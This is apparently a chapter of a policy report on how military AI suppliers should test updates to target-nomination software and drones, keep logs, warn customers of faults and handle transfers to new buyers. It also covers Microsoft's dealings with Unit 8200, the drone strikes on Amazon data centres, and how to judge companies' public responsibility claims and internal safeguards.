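Suppliers will be tempted to choose the category with the least testing, so the manager who has promised an update by Friday should not classify it. Small changes also add up. If officers catch 84 per cent of wrong nominations and each of ten updates lowers that rate by one percentage point, a short trial is unlikely to detect any single drop, but the officers end up catching only 74 per cent. The supplier should compare each version with the last one that passed the full test, and repeat that test every year or so even if no single update seems to require it. An urgent security patch can go in before it is tested, with fewer nominations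 a day until testing is complete.

Advice from a supplier's engineers can change operators' decisions as much as a software update can. An engineer who tells an officer that "it always does that at dusk, just approve them" has lowered the standard of review without changing the software. The supplier should record any advice that alters a setting or a working practice and treat it as a software update. Its engineers can explain how the model reaches a score, but they should not say whether a particular object is a target, because they usually lack both the intelligence reports and the authority to judge that.

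### Logs that show what the officer saw

After a mistaken strike, investigators need to reconstruct what the officer saw on screen. For each nomination, the target-nomination software should save the model version, the threshold, the cropped image, the explanation, the dates of the intelligence records and whether the officer opened the full image. It has to save the text of the explanation because a language model may produce different wording when investigators run it again. At five megabytes each, 185 nominations a day would add less than a gigabyte to the log, so storage costs don't justify saving less.

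The log should also cover refusals, because they can reveal that officers are reviewing less carefully before anyone dies as a result. If officers refuse 80 per cent of the wrong nominations and 10 per cent of the right ones, they approve about 54 per cent of the looser list. If approvals rise to 80 per cent after an update, either the list has improved or the officers have stopped looking closely. Checking a sample of the approved targets against other intelligence would show which has happened.

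Officers may worry that their superiors will use the log against them, and with good reason if it records only clicks. If it also records what the system displayed, such as a tightly cropped image and a ten-year-old database entry, it may show that the officer had little chance of noticing the mistake. Since the log also reveals targets and methods, the buyer should hold it, preferably outside the unit that approves the strikes, and give the supplier only the parts relevant to a fault.

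### Warning other users and investigating mistakes

A fault that one army discovers probably affects every army with the same product, so the supplier should warn all of them quickly. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft only ten days apart. The army that found the fault may want to keep the incident secret, but a warning need not mention it. Other users would have the information they need from a notice such as "On snow-covered roads, the model labels some ambulances as military trucks; do not use it there until version 7." That notice would also help an enemy who obtained it, so the supplier should send it through secure channels. Contracts should permit these warnings in advance. If the fault lies in a licensed model, the model's maker has to warn every company that built a product around it.

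The supplier and the buyer should also agree before deployment who will investigate a mistaken strike. The supplier would prefer to blame the officer's carelessness, and the buyer may prefer to blame a software defect. A security-cleared investigator who works for neither and can demand records from both would be more credible. The supplier must keep a copy of the exact software version involved, since the next update could overwrite it.

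Investigators can then show the same screen, mixed in with other cases, to ten trained officers who don't know what happened. If eight of them also approve the strike, punishing the original officer is unlikely to prevent a similar one. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. The test works much less well if the officers have heard about the case.

### What Microsoft could and could not see

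Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, show how hard it is for a supplier to investigate a customer. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, Microsoft developed a separate area of its Azure cloud for the unit after a meeting in late 2021. The unit used it to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200.

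Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. An internal document described "daily" contact between its engineers and the unit. The unit reportedly told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said that it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

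Microsoft had already investigated once, interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May 2025 it reported no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). This finding was much weaker than it sounded, because Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

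After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft ran these servers, whereas Anthropic had no access to Claude on closed military networks. But Microsoft regards customers' files as private, so the investigators did not open the ministry's files. They studied Microsoft's financial statements, emails and other business records, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's president told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled specified storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

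Microsoft had at least some of those business records before any journalist contacted it. It could have asked, without opening any files, why a customer interested in cybersecurity needed so much storage in the Netherlands. Suppliers can agree in advance on what will trigger such questions, such as a sudden rise in storage or heavy new use of transcription. A large bill does not prove misuse, but it is a fair reason to ask for an explanation. Microsoft's terms also required customers to practise human oversight, but the company could not learn from a bill whether an analyst had listened to a call before someone used it to choose a target.

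The employees who know most about a military customer may also be the least free to talk about it. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an inquiry into claims that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The company's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised closer oversight of security clearances in some countries and described an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. A supplier should settle what its cleared staff may tell headquarters before signing a contract, because a clearance can prevent them from explaining a problem later.

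Disabling the services probably did not end the surveillance. *Israel/OPT*, by Guardian reporters Davies and Abraham (2025), reports that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and that it planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that operations had not suffered. The decision ended Microsoft's own part in the project, which matters morally, but a supplier should not assume that withdrawing a service will stop the customer's activity.

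### The fear of a wartime switch-off

Armed forces can find this case alarming for the opposite reason: a foreign company disabled part of an intelligence system during a war. Microsoft acted fairly carefully. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Another company might act on a false report or give in to pressure from its own government. Berger expects that if such withdrawals become common, security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

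Israel had tried to prevent Google and Amazon from cutting off its service when it signed the Nimbus cloud contract with them in 2021. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which draws on documents the Guardian obtained, the contract bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also bars them from suspending or withdrawing access. Israeli officials had feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to leave. Globes reports estimates that Israeli defence units moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the months before May 2026. A supplier that keeps the right to withdraw may therefore lose work to a competitor that has given it up.

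The supplier and the buyer can agree on terms between an instant switch-off and a promise never to leave. They can first separate services whose sudden loss would endanger people, such as missile warning, from those whose loss would not. Only the buyer should hold the controls that stop the strike drone, because an enemy who broke into the supplier's network could also use a remote switch. For an archive of recordings, the supplier could suspend one project and leave the rest alone. If the parties disagree about whether there has been a breach, a security-cleared arbitrator could decide within, say, ten days.

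Stopping updates is less drastic than switching a system off, but it can still harm civilians. As the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, an old recognition model may make more mistakes while officers continue to trust it. A supplier that stops improving a model should still send fault warnings and tell the buyer when its test results will be too old to rely on. The contract should let the supplier end support early if there is credible evidence that the buyer is deliberately attacking civilians, because staff who keep updating the system could then face prosecution.

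### When supplier staff take a direct part in hostilities

Supporting a system closely can put the supplier's staff in danger. The law of war protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), armed forces' dependence on technology companies may bring civilian engineers and technicians onto the battlefield.

In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that sets out three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Its purpose must be to support one side against the other. The guidance is not binding, and the United States does not accept all of it.

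| Work by the supplier's staff | Direct participation under the guidance? |
|---|---|
| Training a general recognition model in peacetime | No |
| Repairing a general software fault during the war | Probably not |
| Adjusting a drone's target list for the next day's attack | Probably |
| Telling an officer which nominations to strike tonight | Almost certainly |

Distance from the front does not decide whether someone takes part in hostilities. An engineer at home on another continent could take part by tuning the drone for a particular attack, while a technician who replaces office printers on a military base does not. Many cases are harder than these, and Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites experts at West Point's Lieber Institute who consider the rule deeply ambiguous when applied to software engineers and AI developers.

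An engineer who takes a direct part in hostilities may be a lawful target while doing so. If the enemy captures the engineer, it may also prosecute acts for which a soldier would have immunity. The supplier should therefore train the buyer's own soldiers to prepare the software for specific attacks, give its staff written limits on what they may do, and let them refuse a posting. These limits also keep targeting decisions with the officers who have the authority to make them. Bruun and Bo expect some armed forces to depend on a supplier's advice during use, and the limits will be hardest to follow there.

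### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. UNIDIR calls the strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

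A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that hosts a bank's website in one room and the target-nomination software in another could meet this test. The attacker would still have to take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm, including harm to the people who work there.

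UNIDIR adds that the attacker must assess the advantage without regard to any backup systems. That is open to question, because if the military work would move to another country within seconds, destroying the building might hardly interrupt it, and it is hard to see how the advantage would be "definite".

Nobody has published evidence that these three centres were supporting military operations. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that commercial centres that support military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but finds too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on Tehran. On the public evidence, Iran has not justified the attacks. But the lack of public evidence does not show that the centres did no military work, because Amazon and its customers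 would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

Iran later claimed much wider rights. On 31 March its state media named Microsoft, Google, Palantir and other American companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. The next day the Revolutionary Guards reportedly called the main companies behind American targeting "legitimate targets" and urged employees to stay away from their workplaces, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. The law requires each site to be assessed separately. A server hall that processes targets for an attack may be a military objective, but a payroll office is not one merely because the same company owns it.

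Suppliers can reduce the danger to civilians by running military work in separate buildings from those that handle hospital records and bank payments. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to take feasible precautions might require this. Separation costs more and makes the military site easier to identify, but fewer civilians would lose services if an enemy attacked it. Suppliers also have to consider the risk of attack when they choose how to deliver a model. Supplying it only through the cloud, as OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon, lets the supplier keep its own safeguards but could give an enemy a reason to attack the data centre.

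### New buyers and new conditions

Another army may want to buy the strike drone after seeing it succeed in a war. Increasingly autonomous weapons are spreading and armed forces are testing them in battle, according to Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026). The drone's success is useful evidence, but mostly of how it performs in the conditions of that war. Suppose farmers in the new buyer's country drive old army trucks that the government sold off. The recognition model may identify the make of truck perfectly and still direct the drone at a farmer. More accurate recognition would not solve this, because the make of a truck in that country does not indicate whether the driver is a soldier.

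The supplier should therefore treat a sale to a new buyer as an update that affects the whole human role. It needs to find out where the buyer will use the drone, check the target types against local vehicles, translate the on-screen text and test the result with the buyer's operators. In 2003, the Patriot's crews used software designed partly for a different kind of war. A similar mismatch can arise without a new sale if the original buyer moves the drone from a desert to a city. Microsoft now plans to review sensitive work again when its scope or the political circumstances change, and a drone maker could do the same when a customer enters a new conflict.

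Sometimes the first buyer passes the product on, perhaps as a gift to an ally under attack. Governments often require a buyer to obtain permission before re-exporting weapons, but this does not ensure that the new operators know what the drone misidentifies as a tank. The original contract should require the buyer to tell the supplier about any transfer and to hand over the test results, a list of known faults and the training materials with the drones. The supplier can then send the new owner fault warnings.

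Some transfers will happen without the supplier's knowledge, so the supplier should build in settings that are reasonably safe for an owner it doesn't know. After a change of owner, the drone could return to the mode that waits for approval before attacking, and allow attacks without approval only after one of the new owner's commanders confirms that the operators have passed the test. The supplier would not need a remote switch for this. A determined owner could enter a false confirmation, but an army that received the drones in a hurry would at least learn that the test exists.

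## Judging a company's claims about responsibility

A buyer can include a right to see test results in its contract, but an investor, a job applicant or a member of parliament usually has to start from the company's public statements, most of which sound responsible.

A reader can test such a statement by asking what would make it false. A company could still say "We keep people at the heart of every decision" after almost any event, including a wrong strike that an officer approved in four seconds. "The drone does not begin an attack until an operator approves it" would be false after a single unapproved attack, which the flight log would show. But a precise statement can still be about the wrong thing. The maker of the target-nomination software could truthfully promise that an officer approves every strike, even if the officer approves all 185 nominations on the list. Outsiders would learn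 more from the share of wrong nominations that officers refused in the last test.

A promise is evidence of care only if careless companies are less likely than careful ones to make it, so a promise that any company can easily make deserves little weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor thinks a company is as likely to be careful as careless, and that 90 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones advertise "a human in the loop". Seeing that phrase should raise the investor's estimate that the company is careful from 50 to only 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful companies but only 10 per cent of careless ones would let an independent tester publish a summary of results, agreeing to this should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent. A refusal should lower it to about 31 per cent rather than zero, because a careful company may have secrets to protect.

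### What five companies promise

The statements below come from product announcements, marketing and interviews, mostly published between 2023 and 2025. Companies revise such material, so readers should check the current versions.

| Company | Public statement | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing | An operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions about the HX-2 strike drone | Whether a drone that has lost contact can attack a target nobody selected |
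| Anduril | The operator of its Bolt-M strike drone decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike | Whether the software ever makes one of these four decisions |
| Shield AI | American weapons will never be fully autonomous, because "Congress doesn't want that" | Very little, because this is a prediction about policy |
| Palantir | Its AIP platform controls what language models can see and do, and records what people and software did | Whether the records show what the officer saw |
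| Thales | Its AI is transparent, understandable and ethical ("TrUE AI") | Whether operators can explain the system's mistakes |

Anduril's statement is the most useful of the five because it specifies which decisions a person makes. When Anduril announced the Bolt-M in October 2024, it also said that the drone could keep guiding itself to its target if it lost contact after the operator ordered the strike. CBS's *60 Minutes* reported the following year that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets an operator intervene. A buyer should ask whether the switch works after the drone loses contact and, if not, what makes the drone abort the strike.

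Helsing has promised human control over critical decisions, but it hasn't said which decisions it considers critical. Until it does, an outsider can't tell whether an operator must approve a strike or can only veto it. Helsing also advertised its HX-2 drone as able to search for and engage targets without a signal. An operator could still have control by choosing the target beforehand, but nobody can supervise a drone from "on the loop" without a connection to it.

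Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous because Congress doesn't want that. This was a prediction about politicians, so Shield AI would break no promise by building such a weapon if Congress changed its mind. The prediction is also weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon's directive already allows fully autonomous weapons after a senior review. An employee who cares about this could ask what the company itself would refuse to build.

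Palantir demonstrated AIP in 2023 with an imaginary battle in which an operator asked a language model for ways to attack an enemy unit and passed the options to a commander for approval. A person made the decision, and the platform's records could be valuable to an investigator. But according to Bloomberg's account of the Minab strike, people also made the final decision there, using Palantir's Maven and an outdated record. A buyer would have learned more from the demonstration if one of the options had been based on bad data and the audience had seen whether the commander could notice.

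Thales's slogan lists qualities of the technology but doesn't mention who makes decisions. Thales could make "understandable" a testable claim by showing officers a sample of wrong outputs and publishing how many officers could identify the fault.

These are short public statements, and the companies may give customers much better documents, so a vague advertisement is weak evidence that the product was made carelessly. *AI companies and the 99 lethal autonomous weapons myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether AI companies really have red lines on autonomous weapons if they cannot clearly define them. An undefined red line may still influence a company's staff, but outsiders cannot tell when the company has crossed it.

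Outsiders can also compare a company's statements with its contracts. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and Privacy International did this in a 2026 report on 17 large companies, including Palantir, Anduril, Nvidia, Amazon and the world's five largest arms producers. They found that companies had weakened their ethical commitments, as Google did when it dropped its weapons pledge. They also object to decision-support software that shortens the time between finding and striking a target, and to the close ties between a few powerful firms and government. Both groups campaign for binding rules. They chose the biggest companies, so their profiles don't show how the average supplier behaves. The report doesn't cover Helsing, Shield AI or Thales.

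### The law that company websites leave out

Bruun and Goussac found that Anduril, Helsing, Shield AI, Anthropic, BAE Systems, Palantir and Lockheed Martin largely leave international humanitarian law off their websites and recruitment pages. Palantir and Helsing are also among a handful of companies, including Thales, Northrop Grumman, Microsoft and Skydio, that present themselves as "responsible" or "ethical" but do not mention compliance with that law as part of the effort.

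A company that sells weapons has an obvious reason to tell buyers that they can use its products lawfully, so its recruitment pages are probably better evidence than the rest of its website. A page about values takes little effort to write, but employing a lawyer who knows the rules on targeting means paying a salary every year. An outsider can also check whether the company advertises jobs in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, since those employees would test whether officers notice mistakes.

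Bruun and Goussac published a short post rather than a full survey, and they give no counts or description of how they searched. A company that uses no legal language may still use an outside law firm, or employ former military lawyers under a job title such as "policy adviser". The absence of legal language is therefore a reason to ask who does the legal work, which a company with a good answer can explain briefly.

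If states published what they expect of suppliers, as SIPRI recommends in its report on procurement, an investor could compare a company's evidence with a list the company did not write. Rewarding companies for mentioning the Geneva Conventions would be a mistake, because they would soon all do so and the mention would become as uninformative as the phrase "human in the loop".

### Three shared standards

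The most detailed guidance for suppliers so far is in *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission, whose members include computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The commission wants developers to work with a system's users from early in its life, to test how people use it in varied conditions as well as how it performs technically, and to include legal and ethical experts in their teams. It also wants makers of general-purpose AI to create methods for tracking whether anyone has adapted their systems for military use, and suggests that governments could use these methods to monitor buyers.

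Some of this guidance would produce evidence that outsiders could ask for. The commissioners recommend assessing error rates across protected groups before deployment, as far as secrecy allows, and recording the points at which people intervened. They also describe "defeaters", signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to question or override the machine. In the target-nomination software, a defeater might be a warning that the intelligence record is ten years old. A buyer could ask the supplier to list its product's defeaters and show how often officers act on them.

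But the commission sets no pass marks, and it often advises companies to address an issue "in demonstrable and proactive ways" without specifying what they would have to demonstrate. It also asks companies to adhere to existing technical standards, which vary greatly in scope. One of these, ISO/IEC 22989, covers concepts and terminology, so following it means little more than using words consistently. Another, IEEE 7000, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. A company that advertises "compliance with international AI standards" should therefore say which standards it means, which product they apply to, and who checked its compliance.

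States produced a shorter text, *Pathways to Action*, at REAIM (2026), the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February. They agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgment, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the task and the operators' training and fatigue. They also recommended linking each system to the particular uses it has been tested for. Readers can easily turn this last recommendation into a yes-or-no question by asking whether a supplier has a list of tested uses.

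Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that have endorsed the text, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, France and Germany. The United States, where Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI are based, is not on the list. Neither are China, Russia or Israel. The declaration also places few demands on companies in any country. The states promised to raise awareness among their own industries and invited companies to address problems with user interfaces "proactively", an invitation that companies can ignore without breaking any commitment. The paragraph on accountability covers states and individuals but doesn't mention companies.

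The third standard is the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is developing with OHCHR, the UN human rights office. They plan voluntary principles and practical guidelines that draw partly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. UNIDIR (2026) announced the framework's launch at the A Coruña summit, but the work of writing it only began there, and UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators at the time.

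The public collaborators on UNIDIR's guidelines include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. UNIDIR states that contributing implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. A supplier that advertises its work on the guidelines may have done something useful, but it hasn't therefore promised anything about its products. Once the guidelines are finished, an outsider can ask the company which ones it follows and what evidence it has for each answer. The company would be more believable if it explained why it doesn't follow some of them than if it claimed to follow them all.

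### Companies that help to write their own rules

The UN framework needs companies' help, but that help could also distort it. In their November 2026 essay for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun warn of a form of regulatory capture in which companies move from giving advice to having undue influence over policies, norms and standards. The danger is greatest while governments are undecided, and they have not yet agreed what they want from the UN and REAIM discussions of military AI. They will discuss this in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 under a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee adopted on 30 October.

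The case for involving companies is strong. Many states have told the UN that involving them can help keep the rules technically realistic. If diplomats proposed requiring an explanation for every target that software nominates, an engineer could point out that a language model's explanations are as fluent for wrong labels as for right ones, and that requiring measured error rates would protect more people. Companies also know which records are easy to keep and which tests take months. Rules that ignored this might be impossible to follow, or easy to follow without improving anything.

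Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. A company might sincerely propose that "a person must approve every target" because its product already has an approve button. Its rivals would support the wording for the same reason, and a ministry without its own engineers might not realise that a rule about how many errors officers catch would be far more demanding. Large companies could also support expensive paperwork that start-ups cannot afford, and the resulting rules would look strict but change very little about the leading products.

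Critics of the AI industry see this as part of a wider pattern. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The paper covers AI regulation in general. In the military case, defence ministries have the advantage of being defence companies' main customers, so they can refuse to buy. But much of the evidence is secret, which gives journalists and academics less chance to correct a misleading claim.

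Secrecy also complicates the drafting of the guidelines. UNIDIR held its roundtable with companies at the summit behind closed doors, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. SIPRI's dialogue between states and industry in September was closed as well. Company staff can talk more freely about failures in such meetings. But UNIDIR notes that some contributors to its framework have chosen not to appear on the public list. They may fear protests or upsetting a customer. Because of this secrecy, readers of the finished guidelines won't know whether a company that benefits from a weak clause helped to write it.

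A reasonable compromise would be to keep conversations confidential but publish any wording an organisation proposes, along with its name. States could then ask engineers with no stake in the products to try to satisfy each draft rule with a deliberately bad system. If a system that allows only a four-second review of a tightly cropped image would pass, the rule needs more work. This testing would be a far smaller burden on a government than the over-reliance on suppliers that Bruun and Goussac warn about.

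### Ethics boards, refusal and executive sign-off

A company can also restrain itself through an ethics board, a right for engineers to refuse work, or a rule that a named executive must approve risky products. Each can help, but these measures have worked rather badly in the best-known cases where they were tested under pressure.

Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, had an ethics board of outside experts. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The board objected publicly, Axon paused the project, and nine members resigned. The board had some effect, but only because its members were willing to resign and say why. They could resign only once, and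 on a secret military project they might not have been able to explain their reasons publicly.

Google announced an outside AI council in March 2019 and closed it nine days later, after employees protested about the views of one of its members. A board that management can easily abolish gives weak protection against a decision management badly wants to make.

Employees can use a right to refuse military work only if they know what their work is for. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in 2018 that employees who objected to military projects could ask to move to other work. When the company then agreed to adapt its HoloLens headsets for American soldiers, a group of employees replied that this option did not help engineers who had already built the headset for civilian uses. They also complained that Microsoft did not properly inform workers about how customers would use their work, but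 the company kept the contract.

Even a well-informed refusal mainly protects the engineer's conscience, because the company can give the task to someone else. It changes the product only if many engineers refuse or the one refusing is hard to replace. Google's staff had such influence over Project Maven in 2018. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its Nimbus contract with Israel, saying that they had disrupted its workplaces. Occupying an office is different from signing a letter, but the dismissals probably made other staff more cautious.

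A right to object is more useful for human oversight than a right to leave the project. GC REAIM wants all team members to be able to question a system's "necessity, purpose, and alternatives" through clear channels. A company could go further and delay a release until a named executive has answered each safety objection in writing. If an engineer reports that officers keep missing buildings outside the image crop, the executive would have to widen the crop, order a test or sign a statement accepting the risk. The engineer needs protection from retaliation, and some of the people who hear objections need security clearances, because otherwise the most serious objections may reach nobody.

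Executive sign-off has worked in other fields partly because the signature has legal consequences. American law has required the heads of listed companies to certify their financial reports since 2002, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison. An internal signature on a weapon's test report has no comparable consequences unless a contract or law creates them. There is very little public evidence about how such signatures work in military AI companies. Sign-off is also risky if the executive who signs has promised the sale. A safer rule would require a second signature from someone whose pay does not depend on the sale, and would send disagreements to the board of directors.

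These cases may make internal safeguards look worse than they are, because boards that quietly persuade a company to fix a display do not make the news. Anthropic's leaders also kept two usage restrictions in 2026 even though doing so put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, so commitments can survive commercial pressure. But that depended on a few executives, and others could have decided differently.

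Outsiders should ask whether a safeguard exists and what it has done. If a review board has examined forty products and never delayed, changed or rejected one, either all the products were excellent or the board has no real power. A company can publish the number of reviews, objections and changes without revealing anything about a weapon. It should count changes to marketing, such as a reworded brochure, separately from changes to the product, such as a redesigned screen.

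### Questions to ask and documents to request

A company may have good reasons not to publish some of these documents, but it can still say whether each one exists, when someone last updated it and who outside the company has read it.

| Question | Document that would answer it | Who can usually obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does a person make, and what happens if that person does not respond or the link fails? | The product's requirements and the operator's manual | The buyer, or a legislator who asks the buyer |
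| How often do trained operators catch the system's mistakes? | The report of a joint test, including the number of operators and the failures | The buyer or a security-cleared auditor |
| Which uses and conditions has the company tested? | A list of tested uses and known weaknesses for the current version | The buyer; the company could publish a summary |
| What may customers not do, and who would detect a breach? | The contract's usage restrictions and audit terms | The buyer; anyone, if the company publishes them |
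| Who advises the engineers on the law of war? | Job descriptions and written legal advice | Anyone can read job advertisements; the buyer can ask for the advice |
| Has an internal review ever stopped or changed a product? | The record of reviews, objections and outcomes | Directors and some employees; investors can ask for totals |
| What did the company do after its last serious fault? | The fault notice, the investigation report and the results of the retest | Existing customers and official investigators |
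| Which rules has the company asked governments to change? | Lobbying records and submissions to public consultations | Anyone, where the law requires publication |
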